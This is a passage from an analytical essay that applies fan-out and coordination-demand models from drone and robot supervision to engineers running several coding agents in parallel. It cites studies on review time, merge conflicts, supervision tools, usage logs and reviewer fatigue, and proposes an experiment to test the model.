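| 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 2.8 | 2.8 |
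| 60 minutes | 18 minutes | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| 480 minutes | 123 minutes | 4.9 | 88.3 |

However long the runs get, fan-out can't exceed 1 + 1/*r*, which is 5 here. Lengthening runs from 10 minutes to an hour helps because the engineer spends the fixed time *a* less often. Going from one hour to eight adds only about half a session, and each run then ends in a two-hour review. Once runs last an hour, the engineer gains much more by reducing *r*. Halving *r* raises fan-out from 4.3 to 6.7, while halving *a* raises it to 4.6.

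Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, reaches a similar conclusion from Amdahl's law. Under this law, the speed-up from doing work in parallel can't exceed 1 divided by the share of the work that must be done one step at a time. In the example, every minute of agent work requires a quarter of a minute of review, so review makes up 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the total. That limits the speed-up to 1/0.2, or 5, which matches the ceiling on fan-out. Osmani, writing from experience, puts the number of agents most engineers can properly review at "a low single digit".

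*r* depends heavily on the task. An agent that spends an hour testing ways to speed up a database query may change only three lines. Another may write so much in ten minutes that reading it takes fifteen, which puts *r* at 1.5 and the ceiling below two sessions. A faster model also raises *r*, because it produces the same code in less time. If it works twice as fast, the ceiling in the example drops from five sessions to three, though the engineer still reviews just as much code per hour.

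Review time may also grow faster than run length, since a reader has to keep more parts of a large change in mind. If that adds 0.001 × NT² minutes to each interaction in the example, fan-out peaks at 3.8 with runs of about 55 minutes and falls to 2.4 with eight-hour runs. But reviewers may not spend the extra time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites earlier research showing that large changes tend to get less useful feedback.

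### Robots that bring back pictures

Drones also produce material that people have to examine, such as video. In many studies of operator capacity, the operator doesn't do this work, but some studies of search-and-rescue robots include it. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) gave people 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots. Some participants only directed the robots, some only searched for victims with the cameras, and some did both. Those who did both performed better with 8 robots than with 4, but worse with 12.

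In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien tested the effect of automating route planning. Each of 30 pairs of people shared 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. Half of the pairs planned the robots' routes, and the other half worked with robots that planned their own.

| Average per pair | People planned routes | Robots planned routes |
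|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |

The pairs with self-steering robots found more victims because their robots covered more ground, but they found no more per square metre than the other pairs. They also missed many more sightings, probably because the robots sent back more pictures than two people could inspect. An engineer who lets agents write all the code may likewise get more done but miss more when reviewing it.

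Unlike live video, code can be read at any time. *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* describes an attempt to give robot operators the same flexibility by storing panoramic images on a map for them to view at their own pace. The researchers expected this to reduce workload, since operators would no longer have to keep up with the cameras.

### What the records show about review time

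No large dataset measures *r* directly. Most of the evidence comes from pull requests, which are changes an author submits for review before anyone merges them. Their timestamps show how long a change was open, but not how long anyone spent reading it.

In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), projects merged 57.7% of the accepted agent-written pull requests within six minutes. Accepted pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Engineers may have already read the code during the session for some of the six-minute merges, and software may have merged others automatically. Reviewers may have spent ten minutes of the 2.2 hours reading the code, or an hour.

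According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to 2–3 hours by early 2026, though it stayed below the median for people's pull requests. The share of agents' pull requests that got a review also rose, so at least some of the increase in merge time came from more checking.

Reviews that happen later can also be less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests waited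 longer in a queue and reviewers spent less time on each.

The researchers attribute the higher approval rate mainly to habit, citing a fall in approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects. But the agents also improved during those months, and the study did not measure code quality. The result shows that *r* can fall with experience, but not whether the fall was justified.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests from agents in popular GitHub projects. The projects merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. At that rate, an engineer who keeps four agents working would accept about 2.5 agents' worth of work. This estimate probably overstates the loss for parallel sessions, because an engineer can send a change back to the agent instead of rejecting it. Some rejections also take almost no review time. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag,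 2026) summarises research in which common reasons for rejection included duplicates, failing tests and reviewers abandoning the pull request.

### Review work inside companies

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The company gave them AI coding tools without spending limits. Output had nearly doubled after ten months, and the additional pull requests were larger than before. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers were soon reviewing more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

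Engineers undid merged changes about as often as before, and the rate of later fixes also stayed flat. This is evidence that the company could manage with less human review. It is weaker evidence that the code was as good, because engineers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they may never undo a design that makes future work harder.

*Level Up!* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review. At 8 hours a week and an *r* of 0.25, that person could review 32 hours of agent work, less than one agent produces in a 40-hour week, even ignoring the fixed time each interaction takes. The ceiling of five sessions applies only to someone who supervises agents all day and reviews nobody else's code.

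The work reviewers do is also changing. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 71% said they now look more at high-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they take. When an AI had written the change, running the code moved up by about one place and writing feedback moved down by almost as much. Rankings can't show whether the total time rose, but these suggest that estimating *r* from lines of code would be wrong, since trying out a feature may take five minutes whether it has 50 lines or 500.

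### Ways to reduce review time

Smaller changes are easier to judge, and one reviewer in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) no longer reviews "broad generated refactors in one pass". But each run needs a fixed amount of attention however short it is, and splitting a task repeats it. In the running example, a one-hour run needs 18 minutes of attention, while four 15-minute runs need 27 if *r* stays the same. Splitting saves attention only if it lowers *r* from 0.25 to below 0.1. Asking the agent for less code avoids the repeated attention, although the engineer may have to write a more careful prompt.

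Good tests let an engineer read less of the code. Osmani suggests making the agent supply a passing test or a screenshot, so the engineer can focus on what needs judgment. But tests written by the agent can repeat its misreading of the request. Someone also has to maintain them, which is worthwhile for code that will change often but not for a script that will run once.

Automated review can spare people from reviewing the simplest changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that had handled more than 535,000 changes, with a median review time 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The system takes only low-risk changes, which people would probably also have reviewed faster than average, so the automation may account for only part of the 35%.

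It is less clear that automated review helps with everything else. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), every tool scored well below human reviewers, and the tools rarely raised problems of design, maintainability or documentation. They also often wrote more comments than people did, which gives developers more to read. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. Developers with the heaviest review loads may be the most likely to use it, which could hide a benefit.

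*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already meet every goal of review for routine changes, and that people should keep only high-stakes work, such as long-lived design decisions and security-critical code. One objection is that human reviewers know things about a project that the change doesn't show. Farrag examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one comment, the reviewer pointed the agent to a function that the project already had. An automated reviewer with access to the whole project could also find that function. It can't look up a requirement that nobody wrote down, but *The End of Code Review* leaves such cases to people.

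Accepting code without reading it brings *r* close to zero. With one-hour runs and 3-minute interventions, fan-out rises to 21. Skipping review is reasonable for a prototype that the engineer will throw away. For code that will last, an engineer who skips review can't catch what the tests miss and stops learning how the program works. The next review then takes longer, or the engineer skips it too.

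Some people who run many agents may already be doing this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked merged pull requests in open-source AI projects. Among those from contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that got a human review fell below 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, it fell to about 40%. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with no sign of AI, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

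### Coordination demand

The second assumption fails when work in one session changes what another session should do. Sycara and Lewis distinguish cases where the operator's effort stays constant as robots are added, grows in proportion to their number, or grows faster. All three can occur in the same coding project. An engineer can give every agent a new rule by editing one shared file, which takes the same effort for any number of agents. The effort of reviewing unrelated changes grows in proportion to their number. Connected changes also have to fit each other, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of changes.

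Wang and Lewis, in *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams*, extended the neglect-time model to cover connected tasks. While one robot works alone, the operator may have to spend time on a second robot just to keep the two in step. They call this occupied time (OT) and divide it by neglect time to get the coordination demand:

CD = OT / NT

A value of 0 means the operator can use the whole neglect time for something else, and a value of 1 means none of it is free.

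In a test of the measure, people pushed a box with two simulated robots. When they steered both robots by hand, coordination demand was 1, and nobody did any of a second task. Demand was lower when people could give each robot a series of waypoints, and lower for two identical robots than for two different ones. Steering two robots by hand took up all of a person's attention, even though most fan-out estimates are well above two.

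The same contrast applies in code between three independent bug fixes and three parts of one feature. If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the engineer's attention, as in the earlier example, one cycle lasts 25 minutes. The three bug fixes take 15 minutes of the engineer's time per cycle, leaving 10 to spare.

Now suppose the sessions build one feature that lets customers schedule a report. One changes the database, another the server and the third the web page. When a session finishes, the engineer spends 3 minutes on each of the other two, checking whether its assumptions still hold and telling the agent what has changed. That adds 6 minutes per session, a coordination demand of 0.3.

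| Sessions | Attention per cycle, independent fixes | Attention per cycle, parts of one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 25 minutes | 85 minutes |

The engineer has 25 minutes per cycle, which is enough for five independent sessions but only two connected ones. Few features have parts that all depend directly on one another. If the web page depends on the server but not directly on the database, three sessions need 27 minutes, which is still two minutes over the limit.

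The engineer can avoid much of this by settling in advance what the parts share, such as the names of the fields and what the server returns when something goes wrong. If that takes 10 minutes and the agents keep to it, it saves at least that much time within the first cycle. It doesn't help when nobody knows yet what the parts will have to share, and then it is usually better to have one agent build a rough version of the whole feature first.

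A second engineer helps less with connected work than with independent work. Sycara and Lewis point out that when robots are independent, a team can grow simply by adding operators. Wang and colleagues note that when robots under different operators have to cooperate, the operators have to find each other and coordinate. Two engineers who each supervise half of the same feature likewise have to coordinate as well as review the code.

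### Merge conflicts

Git, the usual version control program, can detect some conflicts between sessions but not the most troublesome ones. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. In a textual conflict, two changes edit the same lines, or one deletes a file that the other edits, and Git can't combine them automatically. In a build conflict, the changes combine but the result doesn't compile, for example because one adds a required input to a function and the other calls it the old way. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but does the wrong thing. For example, one session might change a price function to return cents while another writes an invoice page that treats the price as dollars. Each change works alone, but together they charge customers 100 times the correct price.

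Xu and colleagues measured how often textual conflicts occur by trying to merge pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time in the same project. They used one pair per project, from data ending in July 2025. When both pull requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, 119 of 601 pairs conflicted (19.8%), compared with 48 of 115 (41.7%) when they came from different products.

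Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that agents work without knowing about each other. That may be true, but they had no comparable pairs from human programmers, who also interfere with each other's work. The gap between the two rates may partly reflect differences between the projects, since only 122 of the 2,807 projects in the data had overlapping work from different products.

The expected number of conflicting pairs depends as much on how many pairs of sessions there are as on the conflict rate. Three sessions make 3 pairs, five make 10 and ten make 45, so at a rate of 20%, an average of 0.6, 2 and 9 pairs would conflict. An engineer who gives the agents separate parts of the code should see fewer conflicts, and one who splits a single feature among them may well see more.

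About 42% of the conflicts that Git reported involved one agent changing a file that another had deleted, or two agents creating different versions of the same new file. Whoever resolves such a conflict has to know which version the project should have.

Keeping changes small helps avoid merge conflicts only if the changes are very small, judging by Ogenrwot and Businge's *AgenticFlict* (2026). They simulated merging 107,026 agent-written pull requests into the projects' existing code and found conflicts in 27.7%.

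| Typical size of the change | Share with conflicts |
|---|---|
| 2 lines | 9.9% |
| 25 lines | Nearly 30% |
| 46 to 185 lines | 32–33% |

If size itself causes the difference, splitting a 180-line change into four 45-line pieces would leave each piece almost as likely to conflict as the original. The data include only unmerged pull requests, because merging removes the evidence of earlier conflicts, so the conflict rate across all agents' changes could be quite different.

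Neither study measured how long conflicts take to resolve. Agents can often fix a textual conflict themselves, so the engineer may only have to review the result. Git reports textual conflicts but not semantic ones, which give no warning unless a test covers the two changes together. The tests that each agent ran in its own copy of the code can't do that.

The remedy is to update and retest the other open sessions after each merge, which takes three updates in total for three sessions and ten for five. Agents can do most of this without help, and the engineer needs to step in only when a test fails or a change no longer makes sense. A session that runs all day without an update is still working from that morning's code, so its long review may have to start with repairs.

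## Studies of engineers running several agents

Most of the direct research on engineers who supervise several coding agents consists of interviews, surveys and usage logs. The main exception is an experiment by Long and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Columbia University. They interviewed 14 experienced users in June 2026 and tested a supervision tool, ParallelPilot, with 16 developers in August.

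### How experienced users work

Eight of the 14 participants usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most each had ever run ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had handed small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, they estimated that they did 45% of their coding in parallel sessions and 49% in a single session. The participants were enthusiasts, since Long and colleagues had asked for people with extensive experience of parallel sessions. All came from one research organization, and half of those interviewed were research interns.

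Long and colleagues group what these developers did into five practices. The table's last column, which links each practice to the vehicle models, was not part of their study.

| Practice | What developers did | What it could improve in the vehicle models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Split goals into small tasks, picked one to watch closely, and gave agents the relevant files, constraints and success criteria | Neglect time |
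| Isolating | Kept agents out of each other's files with worktrees, branches or separate projects | Coordination demand |
| Logging | Recorded decisions, attempts and remaining work in text files | Switch cost |
| Observing | Arranged windows so that they could see every session | Unnoticed waits |
| Triaging | Looked for errors, questions and stopped spinners to decide which session to open next | Queue waits |

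Developers differed most in how they isolated their sessions. Two ran parallel sessions only on separate projects, while another let the sessions' work overlap and resolved the conflicts later.

Seven developers kept written logs, and one said he read them to catch up instead of looking at the code. Another returned to a window and could not remember or find what he had told the agent to do.

Ten of the 14 developers kept all their sessions in view at once, but the small windows hid details, and developers who looked away briefly often missed an update. Some discovered only by chance that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

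### The ParallelPilot experiment

ParallelPilot covers the five practices with three parts. A planner identifies tasks that change the same files or depend on each other, a logger summarizes each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, have finished or need help.

Each of the 16 developers worked for 20 minutes with ParallelPilot on one project and 20 minutes without it on the other. The projects were a dating app and a shopping app, each with six tickets. Of the six, two changed the same file, two depended on each other, and one required a product decision. Half of the developers used the tool first, and Long and colleagues also balanced which project came with the tool.

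The first three rows below come from logs and recordings. The others are the developers' own ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of switching instead of progressing | 3.81 | 2.25 |
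| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%. All but the last two differences in the table are statistically significant. Long and colleagues report average differences and significance tests, but no standardized effect sizes for the tool. This makes it hard to judge how much the benefit varied from person to person.

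The increase of about one agent is weak evidence that the tool raised the number people could supervise. Its planner proposes three agents by default, and some developers may have just accepted the suggestion. The developers also watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using the tool, so the experiment can't separate the software's effect from the advice's. Fifteen of the 16 developers had little experience with parallel sessions, and experts might gain less.

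Other features of the experiment could have hidden part of the benefit. With the tool, 14 developers finished all six tickets and had nothing left to do. Six of the eight who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it.

The study's most serious limit is that nobody had to review or merge the code. Long and colleagues checked only that the developers had implemented the tickets they reported as finished. If each ticket had also needed a 5-minute review, with or without the tool, the gain in tickets per minute would have shrunk from 63% to about 20%, based on the study's averages.

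Developers whose planning and coordination ratings improved most also tended to increase their throughput most. Better monitoring was associated with feeling more efficient, but not detectably with finishing more tickets. In the four-drone experiment, by contrast, missing problems was associated with much lower scores. The coding result is preliminary because the study had only 16 people and 20-minute blocks, but it suggests that choosing tasks that don't conflict may matter at least as much as quickly noticing that an agent has stopped.

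Some developers felt less familiar with the work when the tool kept track of it for them. One described using the overview as "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Two others said piecing together each session's progress by hand had helped them remember it. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem. Nine developers saw no difference between the setups in how easy the output was to verify, four said it was easier with ParallelPilot, and three said it was easier with their usual tools.

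### Session counts in usage logs

Logs avoid the memory errors that affect interviews, but they may measure something different from what interviews do. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person, it calculated the average number of main agents active at once, counting only periods when at least one was active. Six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, and the seventh averaged 2.32.

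The seventh person often had ten or more terminals open. That was more than four times his average number of active agents. The earlier queue example shows one way this can happen, since eight open sessions kept only 3.9 agents working. Some of his terminals may also have held finished work. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which let some agents run alone for one to three hours or longer.

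METR also estimated how much time the agents saved. It used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each person's successful tasks, then divided this by the time the person had spent on them. The result was about 12 for the heaviest user of parallel agents and between 2 and 6 for the others. METR considers these figures a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, partly because people used agents for less valuable tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

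METR's measure of people's time also favours parallel work. It counted each ten-minute window in which someone typed at least one message once, however many sessions they used. Someone who wrote to four agents in one window was therefore counted as spending the same ten minutes as someone who wrote one line to one agent. The link between more agents and larger savings may be real, but this method probably exaggerates it.

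A much larger set of records shows even less parallel work. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of Claude Code use at the company's customers. At their busiest, 84% of users ran one or two agents, 11.4% ran three and 4.7% ran four or more. Users had several agents running for only 6.1% of active time, and even those who reached four or more spent over 80% of their time with one.

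Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, attributes this mainly to the limits of human attention. Its figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that many people who never ran more than one agent hardly used the tool. The median person in that group used Claude Code for only 0.7 hours in 30 days, compared with 32.5 hours for people who reached four or more agents. Someone who uses an agent for 42 minutes a month has probably not reached the limit of their attention. Given the difference in hours, it is also unsurprising that the second group committed far more code.

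In a later report on the first half of 2026, Jellyfish found that among the longest 1% of sessions, those with little human intervention produced about eleven times as much net code as those with a lot. Engineers are more likely to step in when an agent is in trouble, so this doesn't show that they should intervene less. Lines of code are also a poor measure of whether the result was usable.

Parallel work looks much more common in counts of pull requests. Xu and colleagues found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same project. But a pull request stays open while it waits for review, and several engineers may share a project. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much unfinished work projects have than of how many agents one engineer supervises.

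### Reported and measured fatigue

Engineers may be able to keep several agents running but find it exhausting. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced this fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The risk was highest among people who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives a rate of 18% for software engineering and development, below the 26% for marketing.

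People in the survey also felt more productive with each added tool up to three, but less productive beyond that, according to Particle.news' *'AI Brain Fry' Emerges as Oversight of Multiple AI Tools*. Those three tools are not directly comparable to the three sessions that most of the interviewed developers ran, because someone using a chatbot, a meeting transcriber and an image generator may supervise no agents at all. The survey also measured how productive people felt, not what they produced, and a heavy workload could lead people both to try more tools and to get tired.

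Agents can reduce total work while making the remaining work more tiring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Relief*, found a similar shift among 44 practitioners at nine organizations, who reported saving time but spending effort on prompting, checking and correcting. The study does not establish whether their total mental workload rose or fell.

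People may also fail to notice the strain. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people rated their workload about the same whether or not they had AI help in understanding code. But their mental load was 11.2% higher with AI, as measured by a detection task that tests how well people respond to simple signals while they work. They were not supervising several agents, so the figure doesn't apply directly to parallel sessions. Still, ParallelPilot's results on effort rest entirely on ratings, so developers may only have felt that tracking was easier.

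### From two agents to a dozen

Engineers' accounts can't show what is typical, but they include details that surveys miss. Simon Willison has said that he can set four agents to work on four problems and be worn out by 11 a.m. He blames how much he has to keep in mind, even when he doesn't review everything the agents do.

The number of agents doesn't determine how hard the work is. In November 2025, Willison gave the same instructions to six agents, each upgrading a different plug-in for his Datasette software. He called this probably his most extreme case of parallel agents, but he had only one set of instructions to remember. In February 2026 he lost track of an entire feature, partly because his computer crashed while he was working in a temporary folder. He eventually recovered the feature from an agent's session logs.

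Rémy Duthu, an engineer at the software company Mergify, wrote in March 2026 that he limited himself to two agents. In June, he reported in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026) that he sometimes ran a dozen and felt less frazzled than before. He attributed this to agents now being able to complete a whole task on their own and to a new view in Claude Code that showed which session was waiting for him. He could also name sessions and pin them to the list, which helped him find them days later.

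Duthu says that he usually has at least ten sessions going, and that more than two almost never need him at once. In the queue model from earlier, with ten sessions and runs four times as long as the interactions, more than two would need attention 95% of the time. For this to happen only about 2% of the time, the runs would have to last 30 times as long as the interactions, or two and a half hours for every five minutes of attention.

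Some of Duthu's agents may need that little help. But he keeps finished sessions pinned until someone has approved, merged and deployed the code, so some of the dozen may not be running. He and his colleagues also review the finished pull requests separately. If the five minutes exclude that review, they understate the human attention each session needs.

At least four changes could therefore explain his rise from two agents to twelve:

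- Better models and a clear goal at the start let each agent run longer without help.
- The new view made it quicker to notice and find sessions.
- He gave agents many small chores from his backlog, about thirty in three weeks, which were probably easier to hand over than large features.
- Colleagues took on more of the reviewing, and for simple changes his team was moving towards checking the intent instead of every line.

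The fan-out equation can't separate the effect of longer runs from the effect of less attention to each run. Raising fan-out from 2 to 12 requires the ratio of neglect time to interaction time to rise from 1 to 11. Runs 11 times as long would do this, and so would runs 3.3 times as long with 30% of the attention to each. Duthu's account fits any mixture of the two, and he also changed his tools, tasks and review habits in the same few months.

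He admits that review "got worse" and that he is not certain all thirty chores were worth a colleague's time. His company sells tools for handling pull requests, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but this admission doesn't make his own way of working look good.

Better models can't fully explain high counts, since some people reached them early. In October 2025, five months before Duthu settled on two agents, the programmer Peter Steinberger said in a post that Willison quotes that he ran between three and eight, most of them in the same folder. The two men presumably had different projects and differed in how much overlap they would accept.

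### Comparing coding agents with drones

Some of the coding evidence resembles the vehicle research in how it describes supervision, as well as in its numbers. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. Thomas Sheridan's framework has five stages, but Park and colleagues needed seven for coding agents: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand, and updating reusable instructions. The developers had seen Sheridan's framework before drawing, which probably made some resemblance to it more likely. Reviewing is the most important stage here because the basic fan-out model has no separate stage for it.

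Wu and colleagues found that how much autonomy developers gave their agents varied more between people than between kinds of activity. This fits the model by Perkins and colleagues, in which actual fan-out depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. But people also use different agents on different projects, so personal caution may explain only part of the variation.

The counts also look similar. Most of the interviewed developers ran two to four sessions. Simulated combat missions went best with two to four drones, and people in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment did best with four to six robots. But the developers chose how many sessions to run, whereas the drone and maze studies tested which number gave the best results.

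Small numbers can also match by chance. A developer may stop at three sessions because there are only three independent tickets, because each extra agent costs money, or because the planning tool suggests three. These reasons have little to do with why an operator struggles with a fifth drone.

The fan-out equation could explain three sessions if runs last twice as long as interactions. GitHub Copilot's median run of 63 seconds would then require interactions of about half a minute, and its average run of 6.6 minutes would require about 3.3 minutes. Both are plausible, so the number of sessions alone isn't enough to tell whether the equation is right. Testing it requires measuring run times, interaction times and the number of sessions for the same people.

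### How to test the fan-out model on coding agents

A useful experiment would change the quantities in the model and check whether the best number of sessions changes as predicted. Engineers could work for half a day at each of several session limits, such as one, two, three, four, six and eight, in random order. They would need more tickets than they could finish, and a reward for accepted work so that they don't just wait. After its earlier trial, in which developers worked on one issue at a time, METR also wants future studies to let them work on several.

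The most informative comparison would vary run time and interaction time while keeping their ratio fixed. One group of tasks might have 4-minute runs and 1-minute interactions, another 20 and 5 minutes, and a third 60 and 15. The plain fan-out formula predicts five sessions for all three groups, while adding 3 minutes for each switch lowers the predictions to 2, 3.5 and 4.3. If the best number is about three in every group, neither version is right, and something else sets the limit, perhaps how many tasks a person can keep in mind.

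Researchers could lengthen runs by holding back each finished result for ten minutes, which gives the engineer more free time without adding code to review. They could also assign larger tasks, which add both free time and code to review. If engineers can handle more sessions when results are held back but not when tasks are larger, then review limits the number.

A study should give some engineers independent bug fixes and others connected parts of one feature. If coordination takes as much attention as the earlier examples suggest, the second group should do best with fewer sessions than the first, even if each agent runs and stops on the same schedule.

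The measurements matter as much as the design:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | Copy a session when the engineer steps in, and see how long the copy keeps doing acceptable work |
| Interaction time and switch cost | Use screen recordings and short spoken comments to estimate when the engineer has caught up and starts on the problem |
| Waiting | Record when each agent stops and when the engineer opens its session, and ask whether they had noticed |
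| Output | Count changes that pass hidden tests and an independent review |
| Missed errors | Plant known faults and count how many the engineer finds |
| Mental load | Use a detection task as well as questionnaires |

Researchers would also need separate data for making a prediction and testing it. Crandall and Cummings found that neglect times measured with two robots gave a very different fan-out from those measured with eight. One solution is to measure times at some session limits, publish a prediction for the others, and only then run those. Researchers should also compare the prediction with a simple rule such as "three sessions for everyone". If the equation is no more accurate than that rule, engineers have little reason to time their agents.

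Such an experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to recruit many engineers for several half-days each. Researchers could start more cheaply with logs like METR's, which already record when people type and how many agents are active. From these they could estimate how long each person's agents run and check whether people with longer-running agents keep more of them working. But people who are comfortable with many agents may also choose longer tasks, so only an experiment that assigns the tasks could show which causes which.
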